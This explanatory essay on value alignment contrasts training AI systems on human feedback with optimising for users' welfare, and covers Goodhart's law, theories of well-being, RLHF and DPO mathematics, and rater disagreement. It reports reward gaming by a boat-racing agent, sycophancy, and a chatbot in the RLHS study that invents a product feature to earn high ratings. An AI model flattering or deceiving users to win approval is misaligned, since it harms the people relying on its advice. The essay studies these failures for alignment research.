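# Learning from Human Feedback and Optimising for Human Welfare: Two Approaches to Value Alignment

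## What is the difference between learning from feedback and optimising for welfare?

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act in line with human interests and values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides this task into two parts. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, to build in.

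Developers can try to align a system with human interests by training it on people's judgements of its outputs (learning from human feedback) or by giving it an objective that measures how well people's lives go for them (optimising for human welfare). The results often coincide, since people tend to like what does them good, but a system can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Objectives, rewards and proxies

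An objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning most relevant here, the system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that it collects higher rewards over time. The policy is the rule the system learns in training for choosing its actions. For a chat assistant, an action is a reply, and the policy is whatever in the model turns a conversation into the next reply.

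A program can compute the reward in a game such as Go, where the rules settle who has won. Most of the things people want from AI systems have no such rules, so the designer has to pick a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what matters. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the score as its reward. The agent learned to circle forever, picking up items that gave bonus points, and never finished the race. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) adds that it went the wrong way, caught fire and ran into other boats.

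They connect such cases with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The designers of the boat agent expected a higher score to go with better racing, and over the range of behaviour they had in mind it probably did. A strong optimiser also searches outside that range and settles on whatever scores highest, even where the score no longer has anything to do with the purpose. Gabriel warns that a proxy can be almost right and still have a disastrous optimum. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the problem to training that treats the reward function as the full definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, although it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer wants.

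One remedy is to limit how hard a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on this approach. Another is to find a better proxy. Feedback and welfare objectives are both attempts at this, but they still rely on proxies, such as a rating for a good answer or a life satisfaction survey for a good life. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes more generally that many techniques for shaping an AI system's objectives work through a proxy.

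### One reply, two scores

An accountant asks a chat assistant whether she should leave her job, and the assistant advises her to resign. To set the reward for that reply, the developer could ask her to rate it that evening or find out how she is doing a year later.

If the developer uses the rating, the reward depends on what the accountant thinks of the reply, whereas if the developer uses the later measurement, it depends on how her life is going, even if she has forgotten the conversation. Let *y* be the reply, *J*(*y*) a person's verdict on it, *L*(*y*) the life the accountant leads after receiving it, and *W* a measure of how well a life goes. Feedback training favours replies with a high *J*(*y*), while a welfare objective favours replies with a high *W*(*L*(*y*)). A warmer tone can raise *J*(*y*) without changing *L*(*y*). A mistake about her pension that she never notices doesn't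 change *J*(*y*) but may make *L*(*y*) considerably worse.

The year's delay is typical of welfare measures but isn't part of their definition. If the accountant rates the reply again after twelve months, knowing how the move turned out, she gives hindsight feedback, which is still feedback because she is judging the reply. If the developer measures her mood on the first evening, that is a welfare measure, though a poor one. Many welfare measures also rely on what people say, but someone who reports that she is satisfied with her life is judging her life rather than the assistant's reply.

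The judge can be a stranger to the user. In BASALT, a 2021 competition set in the video game Minecraft, one task was to create a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Because nobody has a formula for a scenic picture, the organisers planned to show human raters videos of two agents at a time, ask which had done the task better, and compute scores from many such choices. A contractor could compare two replies to the accountant in the same way. The choice of judge matters because, according to the newsletter Interconnects, sycophancy (agreement or flattery that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant) probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the reply.

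Ratings do have the advantage of speed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system would have to optimise well-being over long periods, because what feels good now often works against what is good later. They also argue that such long periods leave developers little chance to test a system and improve it quickly.

### What it is to fare well

A welfare objective needs to specify what *W* should measure. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) points out that an instruction to make people happy might refer to pleasant experience, general satisfaction with life, or something else. Philosophers usually sort the possible answers into three theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* describes.

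Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended on its duration and intensity, so a developer who followed him would add up the accountant's pleasant hours after her decision, weight them by intensity and subtract the painful ones. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give her any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her ever finding out that it wasn't real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them. An assistant that kept the accountant cheerful with false news about her prospects would do well on a hedonist's measure. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so the intuition against the machine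 may itself lead to more pleasure. According to the encyclopedia's entry, quick dismissals of hedonism based on this one case are unsound.

Desire theorists hold that people fare well when they get what they want. The view owes much of its standing to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and compare but could observe choices. It also avoids the experience machine objection, because a person who wants to write a novel does not get her wish by hallucinating that she has written one. But it is hard to decide which desires count. If only present desires do, a wish formed in a fit of rage counts in full. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life has a different problem, which Derek Parfit illustrated with a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Taking the drug satisfies a great many desires with no evident benefit.

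Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. For example, a young monk brought up in a monastery might choose to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant, well-informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns, and philosophers still disagree about whether that would be the best life for her.

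According to the third family, objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Critics find this elitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it, and others add autonomy to the list. According to the encyclopedia, a theory of welfare also has no direct moral implications. One can consistently think that the accountant would be better off staying and that nobody may interfere with her decision to go.

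Approval is most plausibly evidence of welfare on a desire theory, especially one that counts present desires. If she wanted a clear recommendation or some encouragement, a high rating is good evidence that she got it, and on that theory getting it made her better off. The rating is weaker evidence if the theory considers her desires about her whole life, or counts only informed desires. She wants a better working life, and on the first evening she cannot know whether the advice will bring her one. For a hedonist, the rating reflects at most one pleasant moment in a year. For a list theorist, it is as reliable as her judgement about the things on the list.

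One can defend approval without choosing a theory of welfare. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson argued, in defence of welfare economics, that preferences are good though fallible evidence of welfare, even if welfare does not consist in satisfying them. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this defence still requires showing that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough. Anyone who trains an assistant on ratings has to show the same. Yet Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that the makers of most widely deployed AI systems assume, openly or tacitly, that a system which behaves as people prefer will also behave in line with their values.

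### Six possible targets

Gabriel asks more broadly what a system could be aligned with. He discusses six targets, and each one after the first addresses a fault in the previous one.

The first is instructions. A system that follows them to the letter risks producing results the person didn't want, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. Expressed intentions are better, because the system then works out what the person means. An assistant aligned with the accountant's intentions would understand that it should give her reasons, and perhaps ask about her savings. But a person's intentions can be irrational, ill-informed or harmful to others.

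A system could instead infer what people want from what they do, which makes revealed preferences the target. Suppose the accountant reads job adverts every night. An assistant might conclude that she wants to leave, though she may only be looking for figures to use in a pay negotiation. Gabriel's practical objection is that many different aims fit the same behaviour. Everyday choices also give little information about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. His deeper objections concern the preferences themselves. People choose things that harm them, they sometimes want others to suffer, and they adapt their wishes to their circumstances, so someone whose employer has treated them badly for twenty years may ask for very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust value alignment.

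Gabriel's fourth target is informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she were rational and informed. This removes many errors, but the system can no longer infer its target directly from observed behaviour, so someone has to decide how to correct the observations. A rational, informed person can also still want to harm herself or somebody else.

The next option is to align the system with a person's interests, so that it does what is objectively best for them. Gabriel includes among these interests health, security, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks this approach has much to recommend it, because people disagree fairly little about the core elements of well-being and a system that promotes them would not help its user to harm herself. He objects on moral grounds that stealing may be in a person's interest, and that punishing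 an innocent scapegoat may be in a society's. The approach also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether future people and animals count.

Gabriel therefore turns to values as the target, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Such a system could consider the accountant's promise to support a colleague through the audit season. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can combine the other five targets, giving some weight to what people ask for within limits that protect others. He leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them.

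A welfare objective aims at the fifth target, interests. Ratings are harder to match to a target. A rating is an expressed opinion about one reply, whereas Gabriel's revealed preferences come from behaviour. Depending on what the developer asks the rater, a rating can be evidence of her intentions, preferences or interests.

Both approaches also require deciding whose judgement or welfare counts. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals and takes into account everyone it affects. In one example, a developer builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. The system does what he wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. The accountant's case is similar. She may rate the advice highly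 and flourish for years in a new city while the family she left behind struggles without her income. To include her family's welfare, the developer would need a social welfare function, a formula that combines the welfare of several people into one number.

### Four kinds of system

A developer can use human feedback, a welfare objective, both, or neither. Shah and colleagues mention real systems for three of these combinations, but it is harder to find one that uses both.

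| | Welfare objective | No welfare objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback** | Chat assistants that combine users' ratings with measures of long-term benefit (nearest case: ChatGPT under OpenAI's plans of 2025) | Article summarisers that learn from people's comparisons of summaries |
| **No human feedback** | Recommender systems that companies adjust to promote users' subjective well-being | Game-playing agents for Go, Dota and StarCraft with a coded reward |

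In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues built the summariser by combining imitation of human summaries with learning from people's choices between summaries. The training used people's judgements of the text but no information about how readers fared afterwards. The game-playing agents, from 2016 to 2019, needed neither signal because a program could calculate their reward.

The table includes only recommender systems that companies have tried to steer towards subjective well-being. Shah and colleagues observed in 2021 that complaints about polarisation and extremist content had persisted despite these efforts, although other researchers dispute the harm. They took this as a sign that nobody knew how to optimise for subjective well-being. The table excludes recommenders that maximise clicks or watch time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such measures often leave out well-being and can work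 against it, so they are not welfare objectives. They are not quite human feedback either, because a person who clicks is choosing what to look at, not judging the result.

The nearest case of combining both signals comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the assistant flattering and too ready to agree. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That August it wrote that it was getting better at measuring usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also wanted ChatGPT to guide people through personal difficulties without deciding for them. The Decoder reported that the assistant would stop giving direct advice about matters like break-ups and would instead ask questions to help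 users decide for themselves. It would presumably ask the accountant questions too, where an earlier version might have told her to resign.

These plans bring ChatGPT closer to a welfare objective, but they probably do not amount to one. Long-term satisfaction with a product is still a judgement of the product. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's test is whether people come back and feel that they are making progress, which combines a choice with a feeling. Neither statement describes a training reward that includes a measure of users' lives.

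### When raters predict welfare

The distinction between the approaches can also blur when people give feedback about welfare. Shah and colleagues suggest training recommender systems to promote content that people predict would improve the user's well-being. In the accountant's case, a contractor would read the assistant's reply and say whether she is likely to be better off in a year if she follows it. This is human feedback because a person judges the reply, but the judgement is about her welfare. In the earlier notation, *J*(*y*) has become a forecast of *W*(*L*(*y*)).

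The change of question could matter a good deal. The accountant might give five stars to a reply that flatters her, while a contractor who notices that it never mentions her mortgage might forecast a poor outcome for her. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user tells her assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay the rent. A human assistant would point this out before buying it. Training on human feedback could teach an AI assistant to do the same, without anyone having to measure the user's welfare or list in advance every situation that calls for such a warning.

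The weakness of this method is that the forecast may be wrong. People find it hard to predict even their own well-being, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, and the contractor knows far less about the accountant than she knows about herself. If the contractor is wrong, training reinforces the error, because the procedure never compares the forecast with what happens over the following year. Shah and colleagues also concede in a footnote that people may reasonably disagree about what would improve someone's well-being, and that the method can only match a particular person's predictions.

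## How does a system learn from human feedback, and why has it worked?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output a system tries, and a system may try far more outputs than people could judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. The accountant's judgement of one reply can therefore affect how the assistant answers other people.

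### The simulated backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for tasks without a coded reward, such as getting Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, and a person can't easily demonstrate one for a body so unlike their own, but anyone watching can tell which of two attempts came closer.

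Three processes ran at the same time. The robot's policy tried movements and changed to collect more predicted reward. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A learning algorithm kept fitting the reward model to all the choices so far. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the result by watching it, so the backflip is good evidence that the method can work with informed raters, but weak evidence of how reliable it is.

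Their other experiments are more informative about reliability. They took tasks that already had a coded reward, hid the reward from the agent and asked people, mostly contractors, to compare clips after reading a one- or two-sentence description. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score under the same learning algorithm, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because its short clips are confusing. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

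### Demonstrations and comparisons

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from helping someone. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of similar requests for stories.

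The researchers first had contractors demonstrate suitable replies to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually attempted the task, so its replies were worth comparing.

Contractors then ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine replies produced 36 pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, points out that annotators who compare replies don't have to write perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues had also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

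To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a hidden score *r*, and that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one will beat the other.

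The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. Training adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). The loss is small when the preferred reply scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when the model puts them in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

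The formula simplifies how people choose. If 70% of raters prefer A, it may be that seven in ten always would and the rest never would, or that every rater wavers. The fitted scores are the same in both cases, but the difference matters for how a pooled reward weighs one person against another. A distracted rater can also pick the worse clip however bad it is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, adds that people's preferences can shift as they label examples, while the method treats the examples as independent. He writes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number.

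### From the reward model to the policy

The last stage is reinforcement learning. InstructGPT generated replies to about 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model, rather than contractors, scored the replies. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then made high-scoring replies more likely.

If training pursued the score alone, the policy could drift towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate, a problem known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one trained on demonstrations. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. The policy maximises

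average of *r*(*y*) − β × divergence of π from π₀

The divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the replies the policy gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on replies that the starting model rarely gave. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also helps to preserve variety in the policy's replies.

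For a fixed reward, the exact solution to this problem gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Training thus multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

Suppose the assistant can give the accountant only two replies. In reply A it warmly encourages her to resign, and in reply B it first asks how long her savings would last. If 70% of raters prefer A, the odds in its favour are 7 to 3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. After training, the odds that the assistant gives reply A are the original odds multiplied by (7/3) to the power 1/β.

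| β | Share of A if it began at 50% | Share of A if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 5.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 98% |

With β = 1, a policy that began at 50/50 matches the split among the raters. With β = 0.5 it gives A about 84% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it almost never gives B, although three raters in ten preferred B. The right-hand column shows that when the penalty is strong, a policy whose starting model rarely gave A still rarely gives A.

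The objective makes the middle row easier to understand. With B's reward set to zero and A's to 0.85, a policy that stays at 50/50 gets an average reward of 0.42 and no penalty. A policy that always gives A gets 0.85 minus a penalty of 0.35, which leaves 0.50. Giving A 84% of the time yields 0.72 minus 0.13, or 0.59, the highest of any mixture. If β falls to 0.1, the penalty for always giving A shrinks to 0.07, so there is hardly any reason to keep B.

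These percentages are not forecasts for a real assistant, which has countless possible replies and stops training before it reaches the exact optimum. But the sharpening follows from the objective, even if the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. Training favours the highest-scoring replies, and the objective has no term for reproducing the range of opinion among the raters.

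### Direct preference optimisation

The full procedure is cumbersome, since developers have to train several models and keep generating new text during reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually abbreviated to DPO, by using the exact solution in reverse. If every reward function has an optimal policy, one can also work out from a policy which rewards would make it optimal:

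*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + a constant

The constant is awkward to compute because it depends on all possible replies to the prompt. However, it is the same for each of them, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. The probability that a rater prefers A to B then depends on nothing except the policy, the starting model and β. Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons by minimising

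−log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

This loss replaces the scores in the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities. Each step makes a preferred reply more likely and a rejected one less likely, and the changes are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In the accountant's case, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals ln(7/3) for reply A against reply B. With β = 0.5 and a 50/50 start, this again gives reply A a probability of 84%.

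In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and better at controlling the sentiment of a text. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model have the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different data. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, whereas a reward model can score new replies as the policy produces them during training. DPO also relies on the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that replies can be scored on a single scale. Removing the separate reward model changes how the system is built, but the system depends on human judgement as much as before.

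### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised harmful text. The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They then asked contractors to compare how the models replied to prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set.

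The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% (±3 points) of the time. When GPT-3's prompts began with a few worked examples to help it follow instructions, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 71% (±4 points) of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Demonstrations account for part of the improvement, but InstructGPT also beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone in about 73% of comparisons, which suggests that the later stages added a good deal.

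These figures reflect the preferences of one group of judges, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who worked from the researchers' instructions. To check whether the models had merely learned their trainers' tastes, the researchers hired a second group of contractors who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose data they had been trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. These results suggest that the models had learned preferences fairly common among people recruited in this way, but leave open how widely other people share them.

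Results were mixed on measures that depend less on what raters like. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also followed instructions better, including some that it should have refused. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but had no such advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for toxicity, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

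The researchers traced some of InstructGPT's remaining faults to the feedback. The model tended to hedge even when a question had a clear answer, and they suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories, which the researchers attributed to a lack of training prompts with false premises. RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the researchers largely avoided this loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training.

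### Why it has worked

RLHF has succeeded in large part because people find it easier to recognise good work than to specify it. Lambert asked two chat assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike a question about who is president, this request has no correct answer for a program to check, but readers can still say which poem they prefer. The accountant may likewise find it impossible to write down in advance what makes career advice good, yet notice at once when a reply fails to address half of what she said.

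Comparisons are also quick. The contractors who judged robots and Atari games took three to five seconds per pair on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing. The reward model can then score any number of new outputs without further human judgements. Users of chat assistants can also add ratings as they go. However, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that collecting high-quality preference data on a large scale can be expensive and time-consuming. A careful judgement about a legal argument, for example, costs much more than a judgement about a two-second clip.

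If training goes wrong, developers can collect more judgements on the behaviour that went wrong, though raters can correct only the faults they notice. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. The resulting reward model captured only part of what mattered, and on Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points without trying to score, so the same rally went on and on. When people kept comparing clips throughout training, they saw the new behaviour and the reward model could adapt to it. Developers of language models can likewise gather comparisons on the latest policy, fit a new reward model and train again, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the models trained on demonstrations.

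Language models have a further advantage over the robot, which had to learn how to move. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting desired behaviour from the very wide knowledge and abilities a model already has. InstructGPT's results fit this description. GPT-3 had already learned a great deal of French and computer code from the internet, and InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code even though its feedback data contained little of either. This would also explain why the reinforcement learning stage of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

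### Human feedback in 2026

Developers now use human feedback alongside other training signals. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists two prominent forms of reinforcement learning used after a model's initial training on text. One is RLHF. The other suits mathematics and coding, and uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes from checks such as a software test or comparison with a known answer.

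They report that developers still rely mainly on human feedback to make models helpful and harmless, and they call RLHF the "principal paradigm" for this kind of fine-tuning. They also call positive feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour and mention sycophancy as one result. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes RLHF as a cornerstone of alignment after initial training, but lists familiar weaknesses. For example, reward models give nearly the same score to replies that differ in subtle ways, and heavy optimisation on a narrow signal can damage a model's general abilities.

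Human feedback can reach a model through several intermediate steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, has an RLHF stage for which the developers collected no new human judgements. They took prompts from an existing collection of human preferences but did not use the preferences to train the policy. Instead, an open reward model built by others, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the replies. The developers chose this method over DPO so that the reward would apply to what their own model was currently writing. Any human judgement in that stage reaches the policy through a model that predicts what people would prefer. Other developers generate feedback with an AI system that follows written principles, which makes the human contribution even more indirect.

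It is harder to tell how much the largest companies depend on each method. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which AI systems help people evaluate complicated answers, but note that how much developers use it for their most advanced models is not publicly known.

### Do raters agree, and do they know enough?

RLHF works best if raters broadly agree and can tell which output is better. The contractors behind InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. In the accountant's case, where 70% of raters prefer reply A, two raters picked at random would agree only 58% of the time, so the contractors' typical comparison was less contested. But most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, so the data rarely showed which prompts divided people.

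Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, tested how closely experts agree when they rate AI answers about mental health. The researchers wrote prompts about conditions such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session practising with the scales, three certified psychiatrists each independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm.

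The main measure of agreement among the three psychiatrists was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor. For a single psychiatrist's scores, the correlation ranged from 0.087, for clarity about the limits of an AI system, to 0.295, for active listening. For the average of all three psychiatrists' scores, it ranged from 0.223 to 0.556. On a second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha for clarity about limits was −0.203, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than they would have by scoring at random.

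Disagreement was wide on answers where mistakes are most dangerous. The average deviation was 0.602 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations and 0.598 for those that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. The third put cultural context first and gave high marks on limits only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for limits, including 96% of those that the first gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches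 nobody's clinical judgement, and that longer practice sessions might only make the experts conform.

The study is small and is presented as an existence proof that needs replication with other panels. Its raters also gave scores, while RLHF normally uses comparisons. A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still rank the answers in the same order, so comparisons might have shown more agreement. But they would not have settled whether an assistant must say that it is not a professional, because the first and third psychiatrists would still disagree about which of two answers is better when only one says so. For RLHF in general, the result is a reason to measure agreement on each topic before trusting a pooled reward, especially in medicine.

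Even raters who agree may lack the information they need. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an elderly patient with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls, for whom a blood thinner could prevent a stroke or cause internal bleeding. An experienced doctor would need time to check an assistant's advice about her, and a contractor comparing replies quickly could easily reward the more confident one. In the psychiatric study, one expert said that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said the same answer could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater had to imagine who would receive it.

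The InstructGPT researchers ran into this problem too. They first asked contractors whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They asked instead about features of the text itself, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

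## Why can training on approval produce systems that please rather than help?

The quality of advice depends mainly on what happens when someone follows it. A rater who scores a reply at the end of a conversation has to predict those results, and much of what she knows may come from the system she is rating. The system can therefore earn a higher score either by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic about the advice it gave.

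### Forecasts that the system can change

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this problem using two ways of valuing a conversation. Let *z* be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, *s* a possible state of the world, and EU(*s*, *z*) her expected utility if the world is in state *s* and she acts on what she then thinks.

foresight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from her own beliefs given *z*

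hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a model of the world that does not depend on what the system told her

Her state of mind affects what she does next, so it appears in both values. In the foresight value, it also determines the world in which she imagines acting. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects that imagined world.

Suppose resigning is worth +1 to the accountant if her savings last until she finds another job and −1 if they run out, while staying is worth 0. The real chance that they last is 20%. If the assistant tells her so, she stays, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it convinces her that the chance is 90%, she resigns. The foresight value, which uses the chance she believes, is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value, which uses the real chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Her rating that evening reflects the foresight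 value, so training on it favours the false reply.

Training makes highly rated replies more likely, whatever the reason for the rating. If raters score cheerful exaggeration higher than accuracy, the model becomes more likely to exaggerate, even without any intention to deceive.

### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated online shop. A customer chooses between three products and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of eight features for each product, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see this list and has to ask the chatbot.

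The true utility of the conversation is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer who needs 8K pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set is $1,438, the utility is 0.77.

The researchers trained two kinds of chatbot. For the first, the rater compared conversations as soon as they ended, as in ordinary RLHF. For the second, the rater also took into account the result of the purchase, as simulated by a language model. In the main version, called partial hindsight, the rater learned about the product the customer had bought but not about the others. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer, the rater and the outside world. Each task had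 10,000 training comparisons.

When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback with PPO, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training with partial hindsight gave a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. With DPO, immediate feedback reduced utility less, to −0.51. In one DPO conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its list didn't include that set's resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which had 8K resolution.

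They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each participant went through one of ten shopping scenarios with a randomly assigned chatbot. After choosing whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

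| | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

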